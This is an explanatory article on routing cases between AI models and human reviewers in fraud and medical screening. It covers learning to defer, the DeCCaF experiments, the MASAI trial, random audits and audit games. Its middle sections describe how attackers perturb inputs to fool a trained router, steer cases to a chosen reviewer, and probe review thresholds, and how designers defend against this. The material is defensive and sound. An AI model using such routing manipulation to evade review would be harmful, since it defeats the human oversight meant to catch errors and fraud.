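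Madras, Pitassi and Zemel made this objection in 2018 and called their alternative learning to defer. The designer trains the model and the router together, with a training loss that includes the person's errors on deferred cases and the model's errors on the rest (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, 2024).

Mozannar and Sontag proved what the best possible router does if all errors cost the same. Write x for everything the router knows about a case. The router should defer the case whenever

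P(person right | x) ≥ P(model right | x)

The person may have information that isn't in x, perhaps from phoning the customer. The router can work without it, because it needs only the person's accuracy on cases that look like this one.

With unequal costs, the router should compare what each reviewer's decision would cost on average. For reviewer j, that is

C_miss · P(bad and j approves | x) + C_block · P(good and j blocks | x) + fee of j

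Each case goes to the reviewer, human or model, with the lowest total of expected harm from errors and cost of the review. The expected harm depends on how likely the reviewer is to make each kind of error and how serious that error would be.

Suppose a missed fraud costs $500, a wrongly blocked customer $20 and a human review $3, and people wrongly block 1% of good cases. A card payment and a refund photo each have a 1% chance of being fraudulent. Approving either one without review costs $5 on average. Human review of the payment costs $3.95: $3 for the review, $0.75 for the frauds that people miss and $0.20 for wrong blocks. Human review of the photo costs $6.45, because people miss more of the fakes, which raises the cost of missed fraud to $3.25. The router therefore sends the payment to a person and approves the photo automatically. Human review is worth its cost when the chance of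 fraud is above about 0.75% for payments and 1.8% for photos. A single threshold for both would waste reviews on photos or skip worthwhile reviews of payments.

### A training loss that leads to the right rule

The best rule depends on probabilities that nobody knows, so designers have to train the model and the router on past cases. Most training methods can't directly minimise the number of errors, because they work by small adjustments and need a loss that changes smoothly, while an error count changes in jumps. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and no limit on the form of the model or router, produces the best possible rule. Mozannar and Sontag showed that the loss Madras and colleagues used was not consistent, and proposed one that is.

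Their method treats "defer" as one more answer the model can give. In fraud review, the possible answers become "good", "bad" and "defer", and the model gives each a share q, with the shares adding up to 1. The loss on a training case is

−log q(correct answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] · log q(defer)

If the person got the case wrong, only the correct answer lowers the loss. If the person got it right, deferring lowers it too. At the minimum, the shares are

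q(answer) = P(answer | x) / (1 + P(person right | x))

q(defer) = P(person right | x) / (1 + P(person right | x))

All the shares have the same denominator, so the best rule is to pick the largest. For example, if a case is good with probability 0.9 and the person is right about it with probability 0.8, the shares are 0.50 for "good", 0.06 for "bad" and 0.44 for "defer", so the model decides.

The method is less reliable for estimating probabilities. A deferral share of s corresponds to a chance of s / (1 − s) that the person is right, but a trained model can easily produce a share of 0.6, which implies a 150% chance. This does no harm if the router only picks the largest share, but a bank that wants to weigh review fees or ration its analysts' time needs real probabilities. Alves and colleagues note that later work traced poor calibration to this loss and proposed separate yes-or-no predictions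 instead.

### Training the model and router together or separately

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) distinguish one-stage training, in which the designer trains the model and the router together, from two-stage training, in which the designer trains only the router and leaves an existing model fixed. Most operators who buy a model from a vendor can only use two-stage training.

Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which two-stage training fails. The cases fall into two groups, and a person classifies the larger group perfectly. The model can separate good cases from bad ones only with a straight line. If the designer trains the model alone, it has to fit both groups with one line and probably does badly on both. If the designer trains it together with the router, the model can fit the smaller group well while the router sends the larger group to the person. The example depends on a very simple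 model. Mozannar and Sontag expect larger gains from this kind of specialisation where data or model capacity is limited, so the case for one-stage training is weaker for a large modern model.

Consistency is a guarantee about routers that can take any form, but real routers have a fixed form, such as a neural network of a certain size. Mao and colleagues introduced losses for routing among several experts that, under some technical conditions, also guarantee that minimising the loss will find an error-free router of the chosen form if one exists. Earlier losses for several experts lacked this guarantee. All of these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, but an attacker can make future cases differ.

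*Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) addresses what it calls expert imbalance, a more ordinary problem in two-stage training where a few experts are the best choice for most cases. In the running example, a router that sent everything to the model would agree with the existing router on 98% of cases, but it would leave nobody to review the 475 bad cases in the human queue. Changing the mix of training cases is one remedy, but the router then learns from a different mix than the one it will receive in use.

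### Several reviewers and missing verdicts

The natural way to extend Mozannar and Sontag's loss to several human reviewers is to add a "defer" answer for each one. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that training with this loss goes badly as the team grows. Every reviewer who got a case right adds to that case's influence on training. If six of eight were right, the case counts seven times as much as in ordinary training. Cases that many reviewers get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates on cases where the choice of reviewer hardly matters.

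A later method credits only one correct reviewer per case. This stops easy cases from dominating, but it lowers the scores of the other reviewers who were right, so a reviewer who starts slightly behind can stay behind permanently. In a test with one rare specialist, this method never chose the specialist on cases that several experts got right, while Montreuil and colleagues' method chose the specialist with probability 0.994. A fraud team with one person who can spot fake photos has a strong reason to avoid passing over that person in this way.

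Their remedy is to predict the correct answer and each reviewer's chance of being right separately, then compare the results. On a standard image-labelling task with 32 simulated experts who largely duplicated one another, the combined system was right on 91.9% of images, compared with 90.8% for a model alone and 78.3% for a system trained with one of the older losses. The gain over the model alone is small, and most of the benefit is in avoiding the drop in accuracy that came with the older loss.

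These methods usually need every reviewer's verdict on every training case, but hardly any organisations have this data because they normally pay only one person to review each case. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a method by Nguyen and colleagues that alternates between estimating the missing verdicts and refitting the router, and can also limit each person's workload. The paper's own method needs no router training. It uses conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of possible answers and controls how often the set contains the right one.

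Another approach lets the router choose which information to obtain as well as who should decide. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for settings where each source of information has a fee and the training records may lack results for some sources. The method picks one reference expert whose result is available on every record, then estimates how often each alternative fails when the reference is right and when it is wrong. Suppose that, on cases like the one being routed, the reference fails 20% of the time, and an alternative fails 10% of the time when the reference is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. The alternative's error rate on those cases is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%.

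The 60% is a conditional failure rate, but the router uses it only to calculate the 20%. The router would treat another alternative the same way if it failed on 20% of cases whether or not the reference was right, even though that alternative would catch twice as many of the reference's errors. Ignoring this difference is reasonable when only one reviewer decides each case, but it means that a router can follow the best rule without showing the designer whether the layers catch each other's errors.

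### How DeCCaF assigns cases to a team of analysts

Alves and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, designed a router for the conditions fraud teams face: one verdict per case, unequal costs and limited analyst hours. The router, called DeCCaF ("deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework"), works in four steps.

1. Train a classifier on past cases with known outcomes. It estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent.
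2. Train a second model to predict whether a given analyst will be right on a given case. Its inputs are the details of the case and the analyst's identity, plus the fraud score if analysts see it. One verdict per case is enough, because the model learns what the analysts have in common from the whole team's verdicts and can still learn individual differences.
3. Weight the training cases by what an error on them would cost, so that both models concentrate on expensive errors.
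4. For each batch, such as a day's alerts, list every option for every case: approve automatically, reject automatically or send to a particular analyst. A solver then picks one option per case so that the total estimated probability of being right is as high as possible and each analyst gets the agreed number of cases. (The published formula says "arg min", which would choose the worst assignment, but the text makes clear that it should be a maximum.)

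The solver is useful because the best analyst for one case may be needed more on another. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one more case. Ana would be right on case 1 with probability 0.95 and on case 2 with probability 0.90, while Ben's chances are 0.90 and 0.60. A router that takes cases in order and gives each to the best available analyst would assign case 1 to Ana and case 2 to Ben, for 1.55 expected correct decisions. Swapping them gives 1.80. On large batches, proving that an assignment is optimal can take a very long time, so Alves and colleagues stop the solver after a time limit. They saw no significant improvement beyond 60 seconds.

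The quotas are applied only in the last step, so a manager can change them every morning without retraining anything. The need to make such changes is also why Alves and colleagues reject one-stage training. A model trained together with its router gets no penalty for errors on the cases that people normally take, so it will be weakest on those cases. If half the analysts are ill, the model has to decide cases it never learned to handle. An attacker who can fill the human queue, or make a case look like one the model normally decides, can also get the model to decide such cases.

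Joint training therefore makes the two layers strong on different cases, but this does not protect against errors when only one layer decides each case. A designer who wants each layer to catch the other's mistakes should train the model on all cases and test it separately on those it will rarely decide.

### What DeCCaF's fraud experiments found

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public set of one million synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones. Of the synthetic applications, 1.1% were fraudulent. A separate alert model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided these alerts between a classifier and nine synthetic analysts. For training, the team gave each past alert to one analyst at random, which yielded about 2,900 verdicts per analyst.

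They varied the share of good applications that raised an alert and the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. This gave six scenarios, each run 25 times with different past assignments and analyst quotas. The table shows the average cost per 100 alerts, counting a miss as 1. The earlier method in the table is a version of learning to defer that trains a separate error model for each analyst.

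| Good applications that raise alerts | Cost of a false alarm | Classifier only | Random assignment | Earlier method | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

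Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF reduced misclassification costs by 8.4% on average, apparently compared with the earlier method, since the rounded figures in the table give reductions of about 9% against that method and 13% against random assignment. DeCCaF was clearly better than the earlier method in five of the six scenarios. In the scenario in the table's first row, it did no better than assigning alerts at random.

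In the two scenarios with the lowest penalty for false alarms, the model of analysts' errors ranked their decisions worse than chance. DeCCaF still reduced the total penalty for errors in one of them, probably by choosing well which alerts to leave to the classifier. An operator who sees such a reduction therefore shouldn't assume that the router has learned which analysts are good at which cases.

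The experiment also starts after the most dangerous decision, when the alert model has already chosen which applications to flag for review. At the stricter alert setting, the model caught only 52.1% of the fraudulent applications in the months used to train and test DeCCaF. The other 47.9% raised no alert, so no analyst could review them however well DeCCaF divided the alerts. A bank with those figures would probably gain more from catching some of that missed fraud than from cutting the cost of errors on alerts by a tenth.

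### What synthetic analysts cannot show

Each synthetic analyst is a formula that converts a weighted mix of the application's details and the alert model's score into a probability of error. A random draw then determines whether the analyst gets the case wrong. Alves and colleagues chose the formula to reflect known human traits, such as inconsistency and a tendency to follow a model's score. They also set the analysts' average costs close to the classifier's, because a team much worse than the classifier would be of little use.

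The experiment therefore can't show whether people and models miss the same frauds in practice, because the formula determines how much their errors overlap. It also can't show that a router can predict real analysts' errors. The synthetic analysts' errors depend on details that the router can see, while real analysts may err because a forged document looked convincing or the previous case was upsetting. The synthetic analysts also don't get tired, learn on the job or react to the router, whereas real reviewers' reliability changes over time.

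An earlier test gave a less favourable result. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) presented a dataset with 50 synthetic analysts and results from 300 test scenarios. With a mixed pool of analysts, the best method ranked cases by the model's score and gave the doubtful ones to analysts at random. Its total cost was about 755, compared with about 780 for two routers that predicted each analyst's errors and 918 for the model alone. The prediction-based routers did better only when the pool was made up of analysts with simpler habits, such as relying on just a few details. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to learn which frauds each analyst misses. They also state that synthetic analysts can't replace real ones, and that a working system would need real analysts' decisions.

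These results fit those of Shi and colleagues, whose routers also failed to beat the better single source on real human answers. Most of the benefit in *FiFAR* came from having people review doubtful cases, and choosing which person reviewed each case added nothing unless the analysts were easy to predict. A team with little data should probably start with thresholds and random assignment, and adopt individual routing only if it does better in a trial.

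Random assignment remains useful after that. The DeCCaF paper warns that a router may give its best analyst the hardest cases, making that analyst's record look worse than a colleague's. It suggests regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, so that managers can compare people fairly and retrain the router on current behaviour.

### A field test without an attacker

The best field evidence on AI triage comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to a process in which an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images.

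In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a procedure in which an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations fell at each level. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 to 10 they could also see marks on suspicious areas after first reading the images without them. The system flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and the radiologists were instructed to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

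The reduction in workload follows almost directly from the rule. If nine-tenths of examinations get one reading and one-tenth get two, the average is 1.1 readings instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group for the full trial, a reduction of 44.2%.

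Screening also detected more cancers in the AI group, with 338 among 53,043 women (6.4 per 1,000) compared with 262 among 52,872 (5.0 per 1,000) in the other group. The false-positive rate was not significantly higher.

Early detections alone can't show how many cancers a screening programme misses, because some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial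 met its target of ruling out an increase of more than 20% but did not establish a reduction.

Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who got a clear result, was 98.5% in both. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Most of the improvement in sensitivity therefore came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening rather than from the 11 fewer interval cancers.

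This is good evidence that an AI score can help ration human attention safely in this setting. It isn't evidence for auto-clearing, because a radiologist read every examination. It also can't separate the effect of the routing from the effect of showing radiologists the scores and marks. The routing explains the saved work, but dropping the second reading for most examinations is unlikely to find more cancers by itself. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives some support to this interpretation. It describes a Korean study in which AI support raised detection by 13.8% without any such change in routing, in a setting where a single radiologist normally reads each examination.

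The score was also much better at identifying cancers that radiologists find than those they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, on past examinations from Norway, the version used in the Swedish trial gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but its figure for interval cancers was almost the same, at 44.5%. Some interval cancers were probably not visible at screening, so no score could have caught them all. Still, under the Swedish rule, only one radiologist would have looked at the images of more than half of the women with interval cancers.

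Finally, tumours don't change their appearance in response to the score, so error rates measured in one year are a reasonable guide to the next. A fraud team can't count on this, because fraudsters can adapt to avoid detection.

### When the most accurate allocation is not the safest

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 large gift-card orders a day, 50 of them fraudulent. The model misses 4% of the frauds and people miss 6%, and both do equally well on the good orders. The rule sends all of these orders to the model, which misses two frauds a day where people would miss three. Human review also costs more, so the model seems the better choice.

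Then a fraud ring discovers that a certain delivery address and a few small purchases beforehand make the model approve almost anything. The model now misses 90% of the frauds, or 45 a day. The trick doesn't affect people, who would still miss three a day. But the router's estimates come from old data, so it still uses a miss rate of 4% for the model and 6% for people, and sends every order to the model.

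Retraining corrects this slowly. Suppose the shop learns of each fraud 60 days later, when the card's owner disputes the payment, and retrains the router every day on the latest 360 days of known outcomes. The model's average miss rate in that data has to rise from 4% to above 6% before the router switches to people, which takes nine days of attack data. The switch therefore happens after 69 days, by which time about 3,100 frauds have got through, compared with about 200 if people had reviewed those cases.

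The table compares four ways to handle these orders. The last row assumes that the two layers' misses are independent.

| Who reviews the orders | Frauds missed on a normal day | Frauds missed on a day under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 2 | 45 |
| People only | 3 | 3 |
| People review a random fifth, the model the rest | 2.2 | 36.6 |
| Both review every order, and either can block it | 0.12 | 2.7 |

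Having people review every order would take 1,000 of the team's 2,000 daily reviews, and letting either layer block an order would also add false alarms. Sending a random fifth to people takes fewer reviews but stops few of the frauds directly. It is mainly useful as a warning, because people would see about ten frauds a day and catch nine or so. If the shop also recorded the model's verdict on those orders, it would find that the model had approved nearly all of them. It could then change the routing within days instead of waiting two months for disputes.

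A designer who expects attacks can choose by the worst plausible result as well as the average. For each reviewer, that means estimating the highest cost an attacker could cause on this type of case, then choosing the reviewer for whom that cost is lowest:

minimise over reviewers j: max over attacks a of cost(j, x, a)

People have worst cases too. If forged documents made them miss 30% of the frauds, they would miss 15 a day, still a third of what the model would miss. For other cases, such as fake photos that fool most people, the comparison might favour the model.

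Choosing only by the worst case can waste a lot of money on attacks that never happen, so it helps to work out how likely an attack must be to justify the cost. Here, using people means missing one more fraud on a normal day and 42 fewer on a day under attack. Counting only missed frauds, people are the better choice if the shop expects an attack on more than one day in 43. If the cost of their time is included, attacks would have to be more frequent to justify using them. The chance of an attack also depends on the routing, since a fraud ring that learns no person checks these orders has more reason to try to fool the model.

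## Keeping attackers from choosing their own reviewer

An attacker can influence which reviewer a router assigns to him. In the gift-card example, the fraud ring's trick gets 90% of its orders past the model, while people miss only 6% of the frauds they see. Suppose the shop sends orders from new customers to people and orders from established customers to the model. By hijacking established accounts, the ring can get fifteen times as many orders through with the same trick. A ring whose forged documents get past people 30% of the time and the model only 4% would instead pose as a new customer.

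The more the human and AI reviewers differ, the more an attacker gains by choosing between them. So although diversity helps when both reviewers can act on the same case, it can make a pipeline easier to exploit if each case goes to only one of them.

### Attacks on trained routers

A trained router is a machine-learning model, so small changes to a case can fool it. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks. An untargeted attack changes the case so that it goes to any reviewer likely to get it wrong. A targeted attack sends it to one chosen reviewer, and the attacker may want something other than a wrong decision. In one of the paper's examples, a specialist who earns a fee per case shares the extra income with the attacker.

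They tested both attacks on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories. The router chose among a model that was right on 61.0% of the images and three simulated experts who were right on 53.9%, 45.1% and 5.8%. The attacker could change each colour value in an image by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table shows how often the whole system was right, first with an ordinary router and then with one trained using the researchers' method, SARD ("smooth adversarial regularized deferral").

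| | Ordinary router | Router trained with SARD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Untargeted attack | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Attack sending images to the model | 61.1% | 64.8% |
| Attack sending images to the first expert | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Attack sending images to the second expert | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Attack sending images to the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

The attack affected only the router and left the reviewers' answers unchanged, so misrouting caused the entire fall from 72.8% to 17.2%. When the attacker targeted the model or either of the better experts with the ordinary router in place, accuracy was almost exactly that reviewer's own, so nearly every image was evidently reaching the reviewer the attacker chose.

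The untargeted attack did more damage than sending everything to the second expert because it could pick a reviewer who was wrong on each image. This requires knowing how the router works internally and which reviewers would get the image right. Few fraudsters know that much, so 17.2% is better read as a bad case than a forecast.

SARD makes the router's preferences harder to disturb. For each training case and each reviewer, it searches for the small change to the input that most alters the router's preference for or against that reviewer. It then adds a penalty to the training loss:

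loss for reviewer j = ordinary routing loss + ν · (largest shift in the router's score gaps that a small change can cause)

The number ν sets how much stability matters compared with accuracy on unaltered cases. The method weights each reviewer's loss by the combined penalty for choosing the others, so the router learns most from cases where one reviewer is right and the rest are wrong. With four reviewers and 40 search steps for each, one pass over the training data takes 161 times as much computation as it does in ordinary training.

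SARD also lowers accuracy by 5.8 points when nobody is attacking. Under the untargeted attack, its accuracy is 49.8%, while sending every image to the model without a router would give 61.0%, with or without the attack. On these figures, the ordinary router has the best average accuracy if the untargeted attack affects fewer than about 15% of images, and SARD has the best between 15% and 35%. Above that, the operator would do better without a router. A fraud team should weight these shares by the money at stake, since attacked cases may be rare but expensive.

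SARD gave up less performance without an attack on the other two tasks. When finding objects in photographs, it scored 43.9 on a standard accuracy measure without an attack and 39.0 under an untargeted attack, while the ordinary router fell from 44.4 to 9.7. When predicting house prices, SARD matched the ordinary router without an attack and got only slightly worse under any of the attacks.

The mathematical guarantee of robustness is narrow. Under some technical conditions, minimising the loss with enough data leads to the router with the lowest expected cost when every input is changed in the worst way within the chosen limit. Individual cases may still reach the wrong reviewer. The guarantee also covers only small changes and assumes that they don't affect the reviewers' own decisions. Fraud can break both assumptions. Splitting one transfer into ten is not a small change, and a doctored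 photo that fools the router may well fool the reviewer too.

One-stage systems that treat "defer" as one more answer from the same model have a further weakness, because a single change to a case can alter either the verdict or the route. Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a simpler set of photographs in ten categories. An ordinary one-stage system was right on 82.7% of unaltered images, but only 27.5% under an untargeted attack and 19.8% under an attack that forced one particular outcome. A version of the robust training for one-stage systems raised accuracy under these attacks to 52.0% and 68.7%, respectively, but lowered it to 75.6% on unaltered images. Training the model and router together therefore does not by itself protect against attacks, and even the robust system was wrong on nearly half of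 the images under the untargeted attack.

Many operators rely on sending low-confidence cases to people. *One Word Opens the Gate* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) found that decisions reversed by an attack need not look uncertain, so this routing can miss them. Doubling the human queue wouldn't help if the attacker's payments score like the safest ones.

### Protecting the route

Routing cases by facts that the submitter can't alter prevents the easiest tricks. A bank can route by the total an account has sent over the past month instead of the size of one payment, so that splitting a transfer no longer avoids review. The age of an account is also hard to alter, but a thief with a hundred stolen accounts can still choose to use the oldest.

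Fixed facts also leave out most of what a case contains, so a router that used only these would waste many reviews. A reasonable compromise is to let fixed facts determine which cases must go to a person, and let the submitted content add cases to the human queue but never remove them. An attacker who wants a human reviewer can still get one by adding something odd to the submission. Where people are the weaker layer, the operator should not let a person acting alone overrule the model.

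Requiring human review of high-stakes cases limits the loss from each case that people don't review. If people review every payment above $1,000, an attacker who has beaten the model can take at most $1,000 at a time without human review. The rule is easy to explain and doesn't have to be secret. Attackers may keep payments just below the limit, so the bank should apply it to running totals as well. Reviewers also need to judge each case themselves instead of simply accepting the AI's answer. *Position* (2025), which models attacks on joint human–AI decisions, finds that people's accuracy and their caution in relying on the AI have a disproportionately large effect on robustness.

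Keeping thresholds private slows attackers down, but someone who can submit many test payments may work out roughly where the thresholds are by seeing which payments the bank delays. Varying the threshold works better. In the running example, the team could always review the 1,500 highest-scoring cases and spend its other 500 reviews on a random fifth of the next 2,500. A payment that would have scored just below the old cutoff would then have a 20% chance of human review. If human reviewers catch 60% of the attacks they see, an attacker who kept repeating such a payment would be caught on about the eighth attempt, on average.

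In exchange, the team would skip four-fifths of the cases ranked 1,501 to 2,000, all of which it used to review. The change also wouldn't help catch payments that a very successful attack on the model had pushed to scores near zero. To find those, people would have to review some of the cases that the model scores as safest.

### What random audits can catch

In a random audit, people review cases picked by chance with a known probability, whatever the model's verdict. Suppose the operator in the running example audits some of its 98,000 auto-cleared cases, and an attacker has a trick that always gets payments auto-cleared. People catch 60% of the attacks that are audited, less than the 80% they catch overall, because cases that fool the model tend to be harder.

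At an audit rate of 0.5%, each use of the trick has a 0.005 × 0.60 = 0.3% chance of discovery, so people first catch it after an average of 1 / 0.003, or about 333, uses. At an audit rate of 2%, the chance rises to 1.2% and the average falls to about 83 uses.

| Audit rate | Reviews a day | Average uses before discovery | Uses by which people have caught 95% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 490 | 333 | about 1,000 |
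| 1% | 980 | 167 | about 500 |
| 2% | 1,960 | 83 | about 250 |

These figures assume that one catch ends the attack. If staff treat the first payment they catch as an isolated fraud and recognise the pattern only after a third catch, the averages triple. Slow audits allow more uses, because the attacker continues while the case waits. An operator may therefore gain as much from investigating each catch properly as from raising the audit rate.

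The team also has no spare reviews. Its queue of suspicious cases already uses all 2,000, so a 2% audit would leave only 40 for those cases. On an ordinary day, the team would then catch far fewer bad cases. The full queue catches 380 a day, while 1,960 random audits a day would catch about two a week, because only 25 of the 98,000 auto-cleared cases are bad. Audits therefore need their own staff budget, justified by the attacks they would end and because the team can use the same sample to measure how much the model misses.

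With a $3 review and a $500 loss per fraud, as in the previous section's example, a 2% audit costs $4,410 a day more than a 0.5% audit. It also reduces the average loss from a new attack by 250 payments, or $125,000. The higher rate is therefore worth paying for if new attacks arrive more often than about every 28 days. The rate with the lowest total cost is

audit rate = √[(new attacks per day · loss per use) / (share caught · cost per review · auto-cleared cases)]

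One new attack a week justifies an audit rate of about 2%, and one every sixteen weeks justifies about 0.5%, because the rate grows with the square root of the frequency of attacks. The formula assumes that nothing else would stop the attack. An attacker who makes two payments a day might get 120 through before customers' disputes reveal him after 60 days. In that time, a 0.5% audit has a 30% chance of catching him, and a 2% audit has a 77% chance.

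Audits at these rates won't deter individual frauds. With a 1.2% chance of discovery, a $500 fraud is still worth trying unless getting caught would cost the fraudster more than about $41,000, and someone using a stolen identity has much less than that at risk. But once the method is discovered, the fraudster can no longer use it. The method earns about $41,000 on average before discovery at a 2% audit rate, and about $166,000 at 0.5%. A ring that would have to spend $100,000 developing the attack therefore has a reason to go ahead at the 0.5% rate but not at 2%.

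An attacker may know the audit rate, but he must not be able to predict which cases will be drawn for audit. The system should make the draw after he submits the case, and shouldn't base it on anything he can see, such as the case number. It should also save the result and reuse it if he resubmits the case. Otherwise, an attacker who suspects an audit because his payment is slow can cancel the payment and resubmit it until he avoids an audit.

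### Audit games

Economists and computer scientists study this situation as an audit game. The defender commits to a random audit policy, and the people who might be audited learn the policy and then do whatever benefits them most. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) applies the idea to claims for money. One of its examples is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets, whose administrators can't afford to check every applicant.

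Their smallest example has two types of applicant. In dollar terms, half of the applicants deserve $100 and half deserve $200. An audit costs the office $100 and always reveals the truth, and an applicant who has lied pays a $400 penalty. Nobody gains by claiming too little, so the office audits only the $200 claims, each with probability p. A person who deserves $100 gets $100 by telling the truth and 200 − 400p dollars on average by lying. Lying therefore pays when

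200 − 400p > 100, or p < 1/4

The office values helping someone who deserves $100 at $300 and helping someone who deserves $200 at $400, but it places no value on paying a false claim. At an audit rate of 24%, everyone claims $200. The office gains $176 on each true claim and loses $128 on each false one, for an average gain of $24. At 26%, everyone tells the truth, and the office gains $200 on each small claim and $174 on each large one, for an average of $187. Raising the audit rate by two percentage points makes the policy nearly eight times as valuable. Raising it further is wasteful because everyone already tells the truth.

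At exactly 25%, the applicants who deserve $100 don't care whether they lie, and a cautious office has to assume that they will. The office therefore needs a rate above 25%, but no such rate is the best one, because a rate slightly closer to 25% always gives a better result. The rate also has to be higher if audits miss some lies. If auditors detect only 60% of lies, for example, it has to exceed 25% ÷ 0.60, or about 42%. Das and colleagues leave unreliable audits to future work.

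With a fixed audit budget, the chance that a large claim is audited falls as more people make one. Suppose the office has 1,000 applicants and enough staff for 200 audits. If everyone tells the truth, 500 people claim $200, and the office can audit 40% of those claims, which is more than enough to keep people honest. But if everyone claims $200, it can audit only 20%, and lying is profitable. Both outcomes are stable, and the office can't count on getting the honest one. To rule out the dishonest one, it needs capacity for more than 250 audits, even though it would then use only slightly more than 125. An operator that cuts audit staff because they seem underused may therefore remove what deters people from lying.

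For larger problems, Das and colleagues give a fast algorithm for finding a policy as close to the best one as desired. The policy leaves the smallest claims unaudited and audits larger ones at rates that make lying roughly equally attractive at each claim level. It doesn't always eliminate lying, because preventing every small exaggeration can cost more than it saves. They also find that adjusting the rates to the mix of incoming claims gives no advantage when each audit has a fixed cost, provided that penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments. In their simulations, dividing claims into more levels helped at first but made little difference beyond a moderate number of levels.

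If every approved claim is worth the same to the claimant and carries the same penalty, auditing them all at the same rate minimises the incentive to lie. This result applies directly to auto-cleared cases. But payments differ in value, so a uniform audit leaves the strongest incentive to lie on the large ones.

Suppose 3,000 of the auto-cleared cases are $2,000 payments and 95,000 are $200 payments. With a uniform 0.5% audit, an attacker who uses a trick on the large payments earns about $667,000 on average before discovery, compared with $67,000 on the small ones. If the operator instead audits 3.92% of the large payments and 0.392% of the small ones, the attacker earns about $85,000 on average either way. Both audits take 490 reviews, but the second reduces the most an attacker can expect to earn to about an eighth.

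This theory covers people who lie when they benefit from it, and its evidence comes from proofs and simulations rather than field results. It works best where the defender can collect a penalty, as a benefits office often can. For card thieves whom nobody can identify, a better guide is the value of the attack method they lose when it is detected.

### Unpredictability, fairness and explanations

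Random audits are fair in that everyone with the same kind of case has the same chance of selection, whatever their name or neighbourhood. But they also treat identical cases differently, since two customers can make the same payment and only one has to wait.

Audits can block honest customers as well as delay them. If reviewers wrongly block 1% of good cases, a 2% audit blocks about 20 honest customers a day while catching about two ordinary frauds a week. It therefore blocks roughly 65 honest customers for each fraud it catches. Auditors who suspect fraud should inquire first, for example by calling the customer, rather than block the payment on suspicion alone. If the operator can reverse an approval, it can approve first and audit afterwards, so that honest customers don't notice the audit.

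An operator may also have to explain its decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. Random audits are compatible with this, because chance determines only which cases are reviewed. The operator can still explain a block by citing what the reviewer found, such as a shop's confirmation that an order never existed. Publishing the audit rate also does little harm, since the policies in audit games are designed to work when everyone knows them.

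Private thresholds are harder to defend, because customers can't contest a limit they aren't told. Randomly varying the blocking threshold is even worse, because a bank might approve a payment on Monday and block an identical one on Tuesday, with chance as the only explanation. Pipelines should randomize who gets reviewed and apply the same blocking rules to everyone.

An operator's interests can also differ from those of the people it audits. In simulations by Das and colleagues, the best policy for the agency involved more audits than the best policy for the agency and applicants together. They also prove that heavier penalties can only help, because the agency can then deter the same lies with fewer audits. But their model assumes that auditors never accuse an honest person. Since real reviewers sometimes make that mistake, an operator that replaces audits with heavier penalties will impose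 some of those penalties on people who told the truth.

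## Deciding what human reviewers see of the model's output

The audit calculations above assumed that people catch 60% of the attacks they audit. They may catch far fewer if they can see that the model has cleared the payment. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong, can raise the conditional failure rate even if the model, the staff and the cases stay the same.

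A designer can choose among four arrangements. In blind review, human reviewers never see the model's score or verdict. They can also record a blind verdict first, then see the model's output and decide whether to change their minds. They can see the output from the start, as they do in many systems. Or they can see what the model found, such as the relevant passages of a document, but not its conclusion.
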